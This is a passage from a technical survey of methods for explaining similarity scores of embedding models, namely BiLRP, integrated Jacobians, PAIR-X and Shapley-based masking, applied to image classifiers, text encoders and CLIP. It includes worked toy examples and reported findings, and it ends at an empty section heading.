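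The route to the reference point determines the setting $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$, all activations shrink in proportion, and BiLRP gives the same result as Hessian times product. With a larger $\gamma$, activations with positive weights shrink faster, which limits the effect of contributions that cancel out. For example, if an embedding's only coordinate subtracts one activation from another, and both inputs produce the activations 3 and 2, then the coordinate is 1 for each input and their similarity is 1. With $\gamma = 0$, the activations contribute 3 and −2 in each branch, so the four pairs score 9, −6, −6 and 4. With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5, and the pairs score 2.25, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.25.

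Both sets of scores add up to 1, so we cannot use completeness to choose $\gamma$. Eberle and colleagues got the best results with a small positive $\gamma$ in a digit-matching test with known answers.

The scores can also depend on the arbitrary choice of axes if $\gamma$ is above zero in the last layer. On the original toy encoder, BiLRP returns 6, 1, 6 and 2 for any $\gamma$, because none of the weights is negative. The rotation from the first section keeps every similarity the same but makes one weight negative. With any positive $\gamma$, the scores for the rotated encoder are 5.88, 1.12, 6.72 and 1.28. Setting $\gamma$ to zero in the last layer removes this dependence, and the lower layers can still use positive values. Eberle and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ from 0.5 near the input to 0 in the top layers of the image classifier they studied.

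### One ordinary LRP run per coordinate

A layer with a million neurons has a trillion pairs, so applying the pair rule directly is hopeless for large networks. Fortunately, the fraction in the rule is a product of two ordinary LRP fractions, one for each branch. The relevance at the top is also a sum of such products, with one term per embedding coordinate. The same structure therefore survives in every layer, and the whole calculation reduces to

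$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x'),$$

where $h$ is the number of coordinates and $\otimes$ multiplies every score for $x$ by every score for $x'$. In the toy encoder, LRP on the first coordinate gives $(1,0)$ for $x$ and $(3,0)$ for $x'$. On the second, it gives $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$. Multiplying and adding recovers the table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

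This takes $2h$ LRP runs for a pair of inputs, and software can store an input's runs and reuse them in later comparisons. Another attribution method can replace LRP, but the result is then no longer justified as a layer-by-layer Taylor expansion.

The amount of computation still grows with the size of the embedding. Eberle and colleagues used an image network that outputs 8,192 numbers for an image of 128 by 128 pixels. They added a random projection that compressed these to 100 numbers, which they found gave enough detail. Strictly speaking, this explains the similarity between the compressed embeddings rather than the original ones.

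The output is also large, since two images of this size have about 268 million pairs of pixels. Adding up the scores within patches of 8 by 8 pixels reduces this to 65,536 pairs without changing the total. To draw the result, the software discards weak connections and can raise the remaining scores to a power so that strong ones stand out. Eberle and colleagues warn that this can hide a similarity that is spread thinly over many features, so many features may matter even when the picture shows only a few bold lines.

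### Early findings from an image classifier

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, using the activations at layer 31, just before the classification layers, as the embedding. For two photographs of different birds, the eyes contributed strongly to the similarity, and for two aeroplanes, the front sections did. Less expectedly, the network matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In a pair where each photograph showed a large animal, most of the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one of them.

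They also examined the common claim that a deep network's upper layers respond to what is in a scene regardless of how it moves. They measured this on sports videos by dividing the average similarity between frames at most five apart by the average similarity between all frames. The ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, which looks like growing invariance to motion. Using BiLRP, they found that in a clip of a diver, the similarity did come from parts of the rotating body. But in a clip of a corner kick, a sizeable share came from the corner flag, which stood still behind the player, and in a golf clip, some came from a small red object in the grass.

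A network can therefore score well on this measure partly by matching static objects. Eberle and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, a right answer for the wrong reason, and they saw it again in old astronomical illustrations. The network gave high similarities to drawings that differed by a rotation, mainly because it matched fixed elements at the centre or the border. These are selected examples, so we cannot tell from them how much of the rise from 2.30 to 4.00 came from matching static objects.

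BiLRP also suggested which layer to use for a new task. On pairs of face photographs, the similarity at layer 31 came from a few features such as the eyes or nose, while at layer 17 it drew on more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the top layer had specialised in its original task and discarded details needed to tell people apart. They tested this by training linear classifiers on the activations of each layer:

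| Task | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (UFI) | 605 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Faces (LFW) | 61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Astronomical illustrations | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The accuracies confirm that layer 31 transfers poorly to faces, but they are weaker evidence that the narrow focus in the BiLRP maps was the cause. The maps for the illustrations also narrowed to a few lines at layer 31, yet accuracy on the illustrations fell by only 0.02. Low resolution may partly explain the poor transfer to faces, since the network has reduced a face of 64 by 64 pixels to a two by two grid by layer 31.

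### Matching astronomical tables

Historians of astronomy had a more practical use for BiLRP. Early modern textbooks contain thousands of pages of numerical tables, and finding which books reprinted the same table shows how knowledge spread. Comparing tables by hand requires an expert, so there were few labelled examples for training. Eberle and colleagues built a similarity model that needed labels only for single digits.

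The first part of the model is a convolutional network that outputs ten maps of the page, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Each map has a small blob wherever its digit appears. The network was trained on a few hundred labelled digits and on image patches from pages without tables. The second part has no trained weights. To find the pair "25", it shifts the map for the digit 5 by 8, 10 or 12 pixels and takes the minimum of the shifted map and the map for the digit 2 at each location. The minimum is high only if both digits are present at the right spacing. The model then takes the maximum over the three shifts and adds up the result over the page. Doing this for every pair from 00 to 99 gives an embedding of 100 numbers.

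These coordinates have meanings, unlike those of most encoders. If "25" appears three times on one page and twice on another, it adds about 3 × 2 = 6 to their dot product. The embedding ignores the digits' positions on the page, so it can match two printings of a table with different layouts. BiLRP is still useful for checking that the similarity comes from the right marks on the page. It can propagate relevance through the minimum and maximum operations because both have the scaling property. For the minimum operation, all the relevance goes to the digit with the weaker activation.

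BiLRP showed that the model matched corresponding digits in two tables with the same content, even when the digits were at different positions. When Eberle and colleagues used layer 17 of VGG-16 instead, the similarity did not distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of it came from the table borders. They stress that a single pair of tables was enough to reveal these problems. However, one pair cannot establish that the better model works across a varied collection.

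Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024) provide that evidence in *Historical insights at scale*. They applied the approach to 359 textbook editions printed between 1472 and 1650, with about 76,000 pages, some 10,000 of which contain tables. The detector reached 96% accuracy with around 2,500 labelled digits. When they tested how well clustering grouped identical table pages, the clusters were 90% pure with pairs of digits, 78% with single digits and 64% with VGG-16 embeddings. The clusters also showed that pages dense with numbers became markedly less varied between 1540 and 1560, but this drop was mostly due to tables in editions by the French royal mathematician Oronce Finé and disappeared when the researchers left those tables out.

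### Transformer text encoders

Transformers, which now dominate text embedding, break some of the assumptions behind BiLRP. Their attention layers mix information between tokens using weights that depend on the tokens. Layer normalisation divides activations by their standard deviation, and the common GeLU activation function lacks the scaling property of ReLU. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, address each of these problems without changing the encoder's outputs. During the backward pass, they treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, and propagate relevance through GeLU in proportion to the activation. They use LRP with $\gamma = 0$ everywhere else.

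With all these quantities fixed, the encoder is a linear function of its token vectors, apart from biases. The calculation is therefore the same as in the toy encoder, except that each sentence has its own matrix. The main limitation is that fixing the attention weights removes from the explanation the influence of any word that matters only because it directs attention towards another word.

To test the method, Vasileiou and Eberle trained a BERT encoder to count the matching nouns in two sentences, so that they knew which pairs of words should matter. The average cosine similarity between the pair scores and the true matches was 0.81 for BiLRP and 0.62 for Hessian times product, which uses unmodified gradients. Comparing the tokens' initial vectors, without using the encoder's layers, did better than Hessian times product, at 0.67. The trained encoder did not count perfectly on new sentences,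 so some of the remaining disagreement may be its error rather than BiLRP's.

They then explained all 1,379 sentence pairs in the test set of a standard similarity benchmark and added up the relevance scores by part of speech. In an ordinary BERT model that averages its token vectors, the largest positive contribution came from matching the two sentences' separator tokens. BERT adds this token to every input, so the match is unrelated to meaning. This match mattered much less in SBERT, a version trained for sentence similarity, where noun-noun and noun-verb pairs contributed heavily. SBERT's similarity scores also agreed far better with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.47 for BERT. Matching separators may account for some of that gap, but the two models differ in many other ways.

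A multilingual BERT's correlations with human ratings fell to between 0.25 and 0.36 when the two sentences were in different languages, while models comparing sentences in the same language reached 0.47 to 0.59. The pair scores partly explain this gap. Matches between nouns and between verbs contributed less in English–German comparisons than in English alone. Comparisons between German sentences relied heavily on matching determiners, such as "eine" with "eine", and these matches also contributed less in the English–German pairs.

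On 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, BERT and SBERT mostly matched identical or closely related words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia". Such matching works when the sentences are similar, but it can miss a negation that reverses the meaning. The top matches for SGPT, an encoder built on a GPT-style model, included names of gene-regulating molecules. Vasileiou and Eberle take this as a sign that SGPT handles biomedical vocabulary better. The evidence is weak, because SGPT's top matches also included "regulated" with "of", and its correlation with the expert ratings was only slightly higher than SBERT's (0.70 against 0.67).

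With 768 coordinates, explaining one pair of sentences took about two minutes on a GPU with 12 GB of memory. That is fast enough for studying a model, but too slow for explaining every search result as it appears.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encodings, which represent each token's place in the sequence. This breaks completeness and loses any relevance that comes from word order. The paper proposes treating each input as a set of tokens paired with positions and adding rules for the positional part. BiLRP combines ordinary LRP runs, so it has the same problem if those runs ignore position. For example, two sentences might count as similar partly because the same word comes first in both, and the pair scores would not show it.

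### From pair scores to visible matches

Kauffmann and colleagues have since applied BiLRP to CLIP and to encoders for medical images. Other researchers have changed the method to make its output easier to read. Experts who identify individual animals from photographs, for instance, want to see which spot on one giraffe the model matched with which spot on another. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke et al., 2025) introduces PAIR-X, which is designed to show them these matches.

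PAIR-X takes the activations of both images at an intermediate layer and treats the vector at each location as a description of that part of the image. It links a location in one image to a location in the other if each is the other's closest match. It then applies LRP, starting from the cosine similarity of the final embeddings, to give every location a relevance score. PAIR-X multiplies the scores of the two locations in each match, keeps the matches with the highest products (20 in the published figures) and uses LRP again to colour the pixels that contributed to the top matches.

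This avoids running LRP for every coordinate, but the product of two first-order scores is not a pair attribution. In the toy encoder, multiplying the row and column sums gives 84, 21, 96 and 24. Dividing by 15 gives 5.6, 1.4, 6.4 and 1.6, while the exact values are 6, 1, 6 and 2. The products therefore rank the third pair above the first, although both contribute 6. PAIR-X instead identifies which parts belong together in its matching step, which uses an intermediate layer rather than the final score.

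Shrack and colleagues tested PAIR-X on 34 collections of animal photographs and one of Oxford buildings. They measured, among other things, whether the matches fit a single consistent change of viewpoint between the two photographs. When they compared correct and incorrect pairs with about the same similarity according to the encoder, the matches were more consistent for the correct pairs in 28 of the 34 animal collections. The difference was large for giraffes, whose coats have dense and distinctive patterns, and absent for dog faces. All the animal identification experts they interviewed considered PAIR-X an improvement on existing explanations.

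This makes PAIR-X a promising way to catch false matches. But if two image pairs have the same similarity score and visibly different feature matches, the difference must come from information that the score does not contain. The measure therefore tests whether the feature matches help a person check the encoder's answer, not whether they explain how the encoder reached it.

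## How do integrated gradients explain similarity in text encoders and CLIP?

Integrated gradients can replace LRP in the BiLRP formula. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) derived the resulting method in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* and called it integrated Jacobians. It needs no special rules for attention or normalisation layers and works on any encoder whose gradients can be computed.

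### Averaging gradients along two paths

The Jacobian of an encoder is the table of all its gradients, with one row per embedding coordinate and one column per input feature. Applying integrated gradients to every row gives the integrated Jacobian, which is the average of this table along the path from the reference input to the actual one:

$$J_{mi}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x})\big)\,dt .$$

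The method computes one such matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and weights the result by how far each feature is from its reference value:

$$R_{ii'} = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\Big(\sum_m J_{mi}(x)\,J_{mi'}(x')\Big)(x'_{i'}-\bar{x}'_{i'}).$$

This result comes from integrating the second derivative of $f(x,x')$, the dot product of the two embeddings, with respect to $x_i$ and $x'_{i'}$ along both paths. Each embedding depends on only one of the inputs, so the double integral splits into a product of two single integrals. This step would fail for a model that processes both inputs together.

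By the completeness of integrated gradients, row $m$ of the matrix, weighted by the feature differences, adds up to $\phi_m(x) - \phi_m(\bar{x})$. The pair scores therefore add up to

$$\langle \phi(x)-\phi(\bar{x}),\, \phi(x')-\phi(\bar{x}')\rangle = f(x,x') - f(\bar{x},x') - f(x,\bar{x}') + f(\bar{x},\bar{x}').$$

Averaging gradients matters when an encoder's output levels off. For example, the encoder $\phi(x) = \min(x,1)$, with one feature and one coordinate, maps the inputs 3 and 2 both to 1, so their similarity is 1. The gradient is zero at both inputs, so Hessian times product gives the pair a score of 0. With a reference of zero, the average gradients are 1/3 and 1/2, and the score is $3 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 1$, which equals the similarity.

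On the linear toy encoder from the earlier sections, the gradients are the same at every input, and a reference of zeros again gives pair scores of 6, 1, 6 and 2. For any encoder, rotating the embeddings leaves the pair scores unchanged.

### Finding a neutral reference

The last three terms of the sum are zero if both reference inputs have the zero vector as their embedding, as the input $(0,0)$ does in the toy encoder. If both references are $(1,0)$, whose embedding is $(1,1)$, the pair scores are 0, 0, 4 and 2. They add up to $15 - 7 - 4 + 2 = 6$ instead of 15.

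It is hard to find an input that a text encoder maps to the zero vector. Möller and colleagues therefore used a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length, as the reference input and subtracted its embedding from every embedding, which makes the reference embedding zero. They also replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, because cosine similarity is undefined for the zero vector.

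The shift changes the model. Subtracting $(1,1)$ from the toy embeddings leaves $(0,2)$ and $(2,3)$, whose dot product is 6. The team therefore had to fine-tune each encoder with the shift in place, so the explanations apply to the adjusted encoder rather than the original. They measured the loss of quality on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The best adjusted encoder, based on MPNet, had a rank correlation of 0.859 with the human ratings, compared with 0.876 for the best encoder trained the usual way. For a RoBERTa model with no earlier training on similarity, the correlation fell from 0.861 to 0.777.

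### Cost and error

Each step of the sum that approximates the integral needs a gradient for every coordinate of the embedding, so 50 steps with a 768-coordinate embedding take 38,400 gradients per input. Software can process the steps in parallel, but Opitz and colleagues note that each input still needs one backward pass per coordinate, and that the Jacobians of long texts take up a lot of memory.

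Möller and colleagues reduced the computation by starting from the token vectors at an intermediate layer instead of the input. Each token vector has hundreds of numbers, and adding up their scores gives one score per pair of tokens. The error can be measured as the difference between the sum of the scores and the similarity. At layer nine of the MPNet encoder, 50 steps gave an average error of 0.005. Layer seven needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and the errors for earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps, the most the team could run. In an equally deep encoder based on RoBERTa, the error was only about 0.01 even at the input, so the number of steps has to be checked for each encoder. Even when the total is accurate, the scores for individual pairs may not be, because their errors can cancel out.

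Stopping at an intermediate layer makes the scores harder to interpret. By layer nine, the vector for a word contains information from the words around it, so a high score for "dog" may partly reflect those words.

### Explaining unmodified encoders

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) brought back cosine similarity in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*. They point out that the sum over steps starts slightly away from the reference, so the calculation never has to normalise the zero vector. The calculation also has to hold the lengths of the two embeddings constant for the scores to add up to the cosine. Otherwise, the normalised embedding has length 1 at every step and never approaches zero. In the toy encoder, the normalised embedding would stay the same on the way from $(0,0)$ to $x$, so the scores would add up to zero. Dividing the finished pair scores by the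 lengths $\sqrt{10}$ and 5 gives 0.38, 0.06, 0.38 and 0.13, which add up to the cosine of 0.95.

With cosine similarity, the shifted encoder's scores had a correlation of 0.875 with human ratings, which was not significantly different from the 0.878 of an encoder trained the same way without the shift. Exact explanations therefore reduce accuracy very little, at least on this benchmark, but they still require fine-tuning.

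For encoders that nobody wants to retrain, the 2024 paper offers an approximation that keeps the padding reference and leaves out the shift. Padding should have little in common with ordinary sentences, which makes two of the unwanted terms close to 0. But two rows of padding closely resemble each other, so the third is close to 1:

$$\sum_{i,i'} R_{ii'} \approx f(x,x') + 1 .$$

On the STS test set, 85.8% of the similarities between a sentence and its reference were within 0.1 of zero, and only 6.7% of the similarities between two references were below 0.9. The similarity between references therefore usually adds about 1 to the sum of the pair scores, which seriously distorts them. For two sentences about a dog chasing a cat, the similarity was 0.703, the reference similarities were 0.030 and 0.051, and the similarity between the two references was 0.987. The pair scores must add up to about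 1.61 (0.703 − 0.030 − 0.051 + 0.987). More than half of that total comes from the reference inputs, and there is no way to tell which pairs of words received it.

To see how much this matters, Möller and colleagues compared the exact scores of the shifted encoder with the approximate scores of its unshifted twin. For sentences with a similarity above 0.5, they listed the ten highest-scoring pairs from each encoder and divided the number of pairs on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.83 at layer 11 and 0.60 at layer 8. The rank correlation across all pairs was only 0.40 at layer 9, but that figure includes many tiny scores that may be noise. Some of the disagreement could also reflect real differences between the encoders, which were trained separately. For very dissimilar sentences, the exact and approximate scores did not agree at all. The approximation is therefore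 better suited to explaining why a search returned a document than why it missed one.

### What sentence encoders match

The 2023 study measured how concentrated the scores are in 1,000 sentence pairs from the benchmark. The 5% of token pairs with the largest scores, positive or negative, added up to 77% of the similarity on average. But the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, and for some sentence pairs these top token pairs had a negative total. To bring the standard deviation below 5%, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all token pairs, and for 2% they needed 92%. Looking at only the strongest matches can therefore give a badly wrong idea of the total similarity.

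They also averaged the token scores into word scores and grouped the highest ones by part of speech. Nouns and verbs were the most common, in line with what Vasileiou and Eberle found for SBERT with BiLRP.

The 2024 study used a parser to label the grammatical role of each word in every test sentence. Among the top 10% of scores, the most frequent matches were between words with the same role. Matches between two subjects were the most common, at about 7%, and the shares of other combinations declined only gradually, so the encoders use many kinds of match. The shifted and unmodified encoders agreed well on matches between words with the same role but less well on matches between words with different roles. For instance, matches between a subject and an object ranked much higher in the shifted encoder.

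Negation had little effect. The team took 87 sentences containing "not" and compared each with the same sentence without it. The word "not" should lower the similarity, but its total score was negative in only about 16% of cases for the unmodified encoder and 9% for the shifted one. They also tested 23 sets of adjectives, comparing sentences such as "This house is pretty" with versions that used a synonym ("beautiful") or an opposite ("ugly"). Opposites scored lower than synonyms but rarely below zero.

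These results are weaker evidence than they seem. If the scores come from an intermediate layer, the vectors of the other words may already reflect the negation, so its effect would appear in their scores. The team also found that negative scores are not entirely reliable, because positive scores sometimes added up to more than the highest possible similarity, and some negative scores may only compensate for this excess. However, the conclusion about negation also has support from tests cited by Opitz and colleagues, in which search models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation and most of the models did no better than chance.

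Individual words had strong effects too. Across about 148,000 pairs of questions, some words that appeared in both questions consistently got high scores, including place names like Kerala and Pune and emotion words like "anger" and "boredom". The choice of place name could also change the similarity of otherwise unrelated sentences. For example, the unmodified encoder compared a sentence about a puppy born in a certain place with a question about hurricanes there. The similarity was above 0.3 when the place was Auckland or Cambodia, but 0.13 when it was the USA.

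### Matching captions to images

The derivation does not require the two encoders to be the same, so in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2025) extended the method to any differentiable dual encoder by giving each side its own Jacobian. For CLIP, the references are a black image and a row of padding tokens. Because these go through different encoders, the team assumes that their similarity is close to 0 rather than 1, and that the scores add up to roughly $f(x,x')$. Running the model on the reference inputs would test this assumption for any given pair.

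The result is a score for every combination of a caption token and an image patch. Adding up the scores for a phrase such as "tennis racket" produces a heatmap of the patches that match it. The team made such maps for objects in two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30k, in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They recorded how often the highest-scoring patch was inside the right box, and what share of the positive scores was inside it. They then fine-tuned the encoders on captioned images from the same collections and repeated the test. The table shows the results for OpenAI's original CLIP and for an open version trained on the LAION dataset, with the values before and after fine-tuning:

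| Encoder | Photographs | Highest score in box | Median share in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | COCO | 79.0% → 82.9% | 72.3% → 78.0% |
| OpenAI | Flickr30k | 72.1% → 79.0% | 64.4% → 73.4% |
| LAION | COCO | 63.3% → 83.2% | 49.4% → 71.1% |
| LAION | Flickr30k | 52.0% → 61.8% | 38.2% → 54.6% |

Fine-tuning used CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss and no bounding boxes, so the encoders learned to link phrases to regions from whole captions. The ability varied by object, and in the LAION encoder before fine-tuning, the average share of positive scores inside the box was 92% for sheep and 7% for snowboards. Moeller and colleagues conclude that, despite training on billions of images, these encoders seem to need direct exposure to some kinds of object.

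The attribution method could also cause a poor map. Moeller and colleagues show that Interaction-CAM, an older technique, is a special case of integrated Jacobians with a single step and a reference of zeros. This amounts to Hessian times product at an intermediate layer. With the OpenAI encoder on COCO, Interaction-CAM's highest score fell in the right box 54.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the full method, which suggests that the choice of method matters a great deal.

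The team also removed image patches in order of their scores, and the similarity fell faster than with any of the four alternatives they tested. When they removed caption words instead, a method that fits a simple model to masked inputs did about as well or slightly better. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* uses a more demanding test by checking whether the pair scores predict the similarity of many randomly masked inputs.

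In CLIP, mismatches between a caption and an image seem to lower their similarity. In COCO images with two different objects that the caption also mentions, the attribution score between a phrase and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The score between a phrase and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning. To test this against the model's behaviour, the researchers wrote captions for 100 images, replacing one object in each caption with a plausible wrong one. The similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the attribution score between the replaced phrase and the original object's box. With automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution score in 74.1%.

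The researchers then examined the worst maps, about 200 for each of three encoders, in which less than 20% of the positive scores were inside the box. Around half showed scenes whose contents usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. The rest involved hidden or partly visible objects, unusual scenes, real misidentifications, or scores that extended slightly outside the box. A contrastive loss does little to teach an encoder to distinguish a bat from a baseball field if captions rarely mention one without the other. The high scores outside the box may therefore accurately reflect what the encoder uses.

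Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, applied the method to a classic psychology experiment. People viewing a scene tend to look at the cake before it is mentioned if they hear "the boy will eat", but not if the verb is "move". Using the original 18 images, they computed the scores between each part of the sentence and each object. In all four CLIP models they tested, the verb that singled out one object shifted the scores towards that object before the sentence named it. The method explains the complete sentence, so the noun at the end could influence the scores of earlier words, but this is unlikely to explain the difference between the verbs because both came with the same noun.

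Shankar and colleagues set all negative scores to zero because they considered them unreliable, and alternatives that kept the negative scores worked less well. This does not refute the finding about mismatches, since negative scores can be informative about a wrong caption and still predict poorly where people look.

### Toolkits and embeddings with labelled parts

*Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) introduces XPLAINSIM, a Python package that includes the approximate version of integrated Jacobians and adds support for multilingual and search encoders. The raw scores are often spread thinly over many word pairs, so the package can reduce them to a short list of matches. One option keeps a pair only if each word is the other's strongest match. Another treats the task as an optimal transport problem and finds the best way to move weight from the words of one text to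 those of the other.

The team compared these matches with human word alignments between English and ten other languages. The transport option worked best, with an F1 score (which balances missed and false matches) of 0.64 for the best encoder, compared with 0.25 for matching words in order. The encoders had learned much of this correspondence without word-level supervision. In a search encoder, 97.6% of the scores for common function words such as "the" were within 0.05 of zero, while content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. The method still needs too much computation for long documents unless it is changed further.

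XPLAINSIM also supports a different approach, which trains parts of the embedding to represent named aspects of similarity. This approach builds on S3BERT, which Juri Opitz and Anette Frank introduced in 2022. The user chooses the aspects, such as negation or the people and places mentioned, and supplies a measure for each. Each aspect has its own block of coordinates, and training adjusts the encoder so that the similarity between two texts within that block matches the aspect's measure. An additional unlabelled block and a penalty for departing from the original encoder's scores help preserve overall similarity.

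The dot product is then exactly the sum of one contribution per block. In an ordinary encoder, such a split would be meaningless, because rotating the embeddings changes the contributions but not their sum. Training the blocks on separate measures rules out rotations that mix blocks, but the coordinates within a block can still rotate, so they have no meaning individually.

After training, the explanation requires no extra computation. Opitz and colleagues show a similarity of 0.76 between "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", with the shared concepts raising the score and the different numbers lowering it. The package's third module compares texts without embeddings by parsing each into a graph of who does what to whom and matching the graphs. This makes disagreements explicit, but the results depend on the parser and may match human similarity ratings less closely than large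 neural encoders do.

Labelled blocks show the aspects in which two texts are alike, but not which words make them alike. Integrated Jacobians can add this information because the similarity within a block is itself a dot product, which they can divide among pairs of words.

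## What can be learned by masking inputs and watching the similarity score?

Masking involves hiding parts of the inputs, embedding what remains and measuring how the similarity score changes. It needs only the encoder's outputs, whereas relevance propagation needs access to its layers and integrated gradients needs its gradients. RELAX uses masking to compare an image with partly hidden copies of itself. With two inputs, masking can show which parts of one image make it similar to another, or which parts of the two inputs the encoder matches.

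Most methods in this section build on the cooperative game behind Shapley values, using the similarity score of the masked inputs as the payoff $v(S)$.

### Masking one image

Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, explain image search with a game in which the query $x$ stays fixed and parts of the retrieved image $x'$ disappear:

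$$v(S) = s(x, x'_S).$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, and $x'_S$ keeps the parts of $x'$ in $S$ and takes the rest from a background image, the reference input. The parts can be patches of pixels or locations in a feature map, the grid of activations inside a convolutional network. The Shapley values of this game are a first-order attribution, and the only one that satisfies four rules: interchangeable parts get equal credit, parts that have no effect get none, credits add when games are added, and completeness holds. Parts with negative values make the images less similar.

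For one common design, the scores have a simple formula and require no sampling. Many image networks end by averaging the feature map over all its $K$ locations. If the similarity is the dot product of these averages, every location contributes independently, and location $l$ gets

$$R_l = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \phi_c(x)\,\big(a_{cl}(x') - a_{cl}(\bar{x}')\big),$$

where $a_{cl}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at location $l$ and $\bar{x}'$ is the background image. Hamilton and colleagues call the result a search activation map.

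The map shows how much each part of an image adds to its similarity score relative to a background, so changing the background can change the map. Suppose a network has one channel for guitars and one for people, and the query's embedding is $(1,1)$. The retrieved image has a guitar at one location, with activations $(4,0)$, and a person at the other, with $(0,2)$. Against a blank background, the guitar scores 2 and the person 1. If the background is instead the second-best search result, which shows the same guitar with nobody next to it, the guitar scores 0 and the person still scores 1. The person therefore accounts for the full difference between the two results' similarity scores, 3 and 2. Hamilton and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs of guitar players. The map highlighted the guitar when there was no background, and the player when the background was a picture of a guitar.

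However, the formula subtracts the background location by location. If the guitar in the second-best result were at the other location, the scores would be 2 and −1. Their sum would still be 1, but the map would also reflect a difference in layout that doesn't affect the similarity.

GradCAM, a popular method for making heatmaps from feature maps, can break the rule that unused features get no credit. It averages each channel's gradient over all locations and multiplies the average by the activation at each location. For example, if a similarity score equals the activation at the right-hand location and ignores the left, the gradients are 0 on the left and 1 on the right, which average to one half. With activations of 4 on the left and 2 on the right, GradCAM gives the left a score of 2 and the right a score of 1, although the left contributes nothing. Hamilton and colleagues show this in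 a real network by making the similarity ignore the left half of an image. The problem does not arise if the gradients are the same at every location. Otherwise, applying integrated gradients to the feature map avoids it but takes around a hundred network evaluations.

### Masking both inputs

One score per feature cannot show which parts of an image match which parts of its caption. Suppose the image has two patches, A and B, and the caption has two words, A and B. The similarity rises by 1 if patch A and word A are both visible, and by another 1 if patch B and word B are. If the features are revealed one at a time, patch A raises the similarity only when word A is already visible. This is true in half of all orders, so patch A's Shapley value is 0.5. The other three features also get 0.5. An encoder that matched patch A with word B, and patch B with word A, would produce the same Shapley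 values.

Hamilton and colleagues recover the matching with a second game, in which the players come from both inputs and $v(S) = s(x_S, x'_S)$. They use a concept that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963. The Harsanyi dividend of a group of players is the part of the payoff that appears only when the whole group is present:

$$D(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} D(T).$$

For two features $i$ and $j$, the dividend is $v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$. In the example, the two matching pairs have dividends of 1 and every other group has 0. Shapley values split each dividend equally among the members of its group, so they don't show which features match.

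The Shapley-Taylor index stops the splitting at pairs. Single features keep their own dividends, and the dividend of any larger group is shared equally among the pairs inside it:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{D(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}.$$

A group of three with a dividend of 0.6, for instance, gives 0.2 to each of its three pairs.

On the toy encoder with a reference of zeros, the only nonzero dividends of the dot product are the familiar 6, 1, 6 and 2, so the Shapley-Taylor index agrees with BiLRP and integrated Jacobians. Cosine similarity is less simple, because the lengths of the embeddings change as features disappear. If we count the similarity to an all-zero embedding as 0, the pair scores are:

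| Pair | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x'_1$ | 6 | 0.612 |
| $x_1$ and $x'_2$ | 1 | 0.337 |
| $x_2$ and $x'_1$ | 6 | 0.255 |
| $x_2$ and $x'_2$ | 2 | 0.566 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | −0.402 |
| $x'_1$ and $x'_2$ | 0 | −0.420 |
| Total | 15 | 0.949 |

In each of the last two pairs, both features come from the same input. These pairs have negative scores because their features partly duplicate each other, as in the RELAX example. Masking includes these within-input terms in the explanation, whereas the earlier methods avoided them by holding the lengths constant.

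Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, criticise the Shapley-Taylor index for judging single features only by what they do alone. In their example, 11 people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, but friction between each pair subtracts 0.1. A person working alone achieves nothing, so the index gives each individual 0. The full team's payoff of 5.5 is therefore split among the 55 pairs, which get +0.1 each, as if working together helped. Tsai and colleagues instead choose the scores that best predict the payoff of every possible team. Their index gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, which is much closer to the 1 and −0.1 used to define the payoff.

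### Estimating every pair at once

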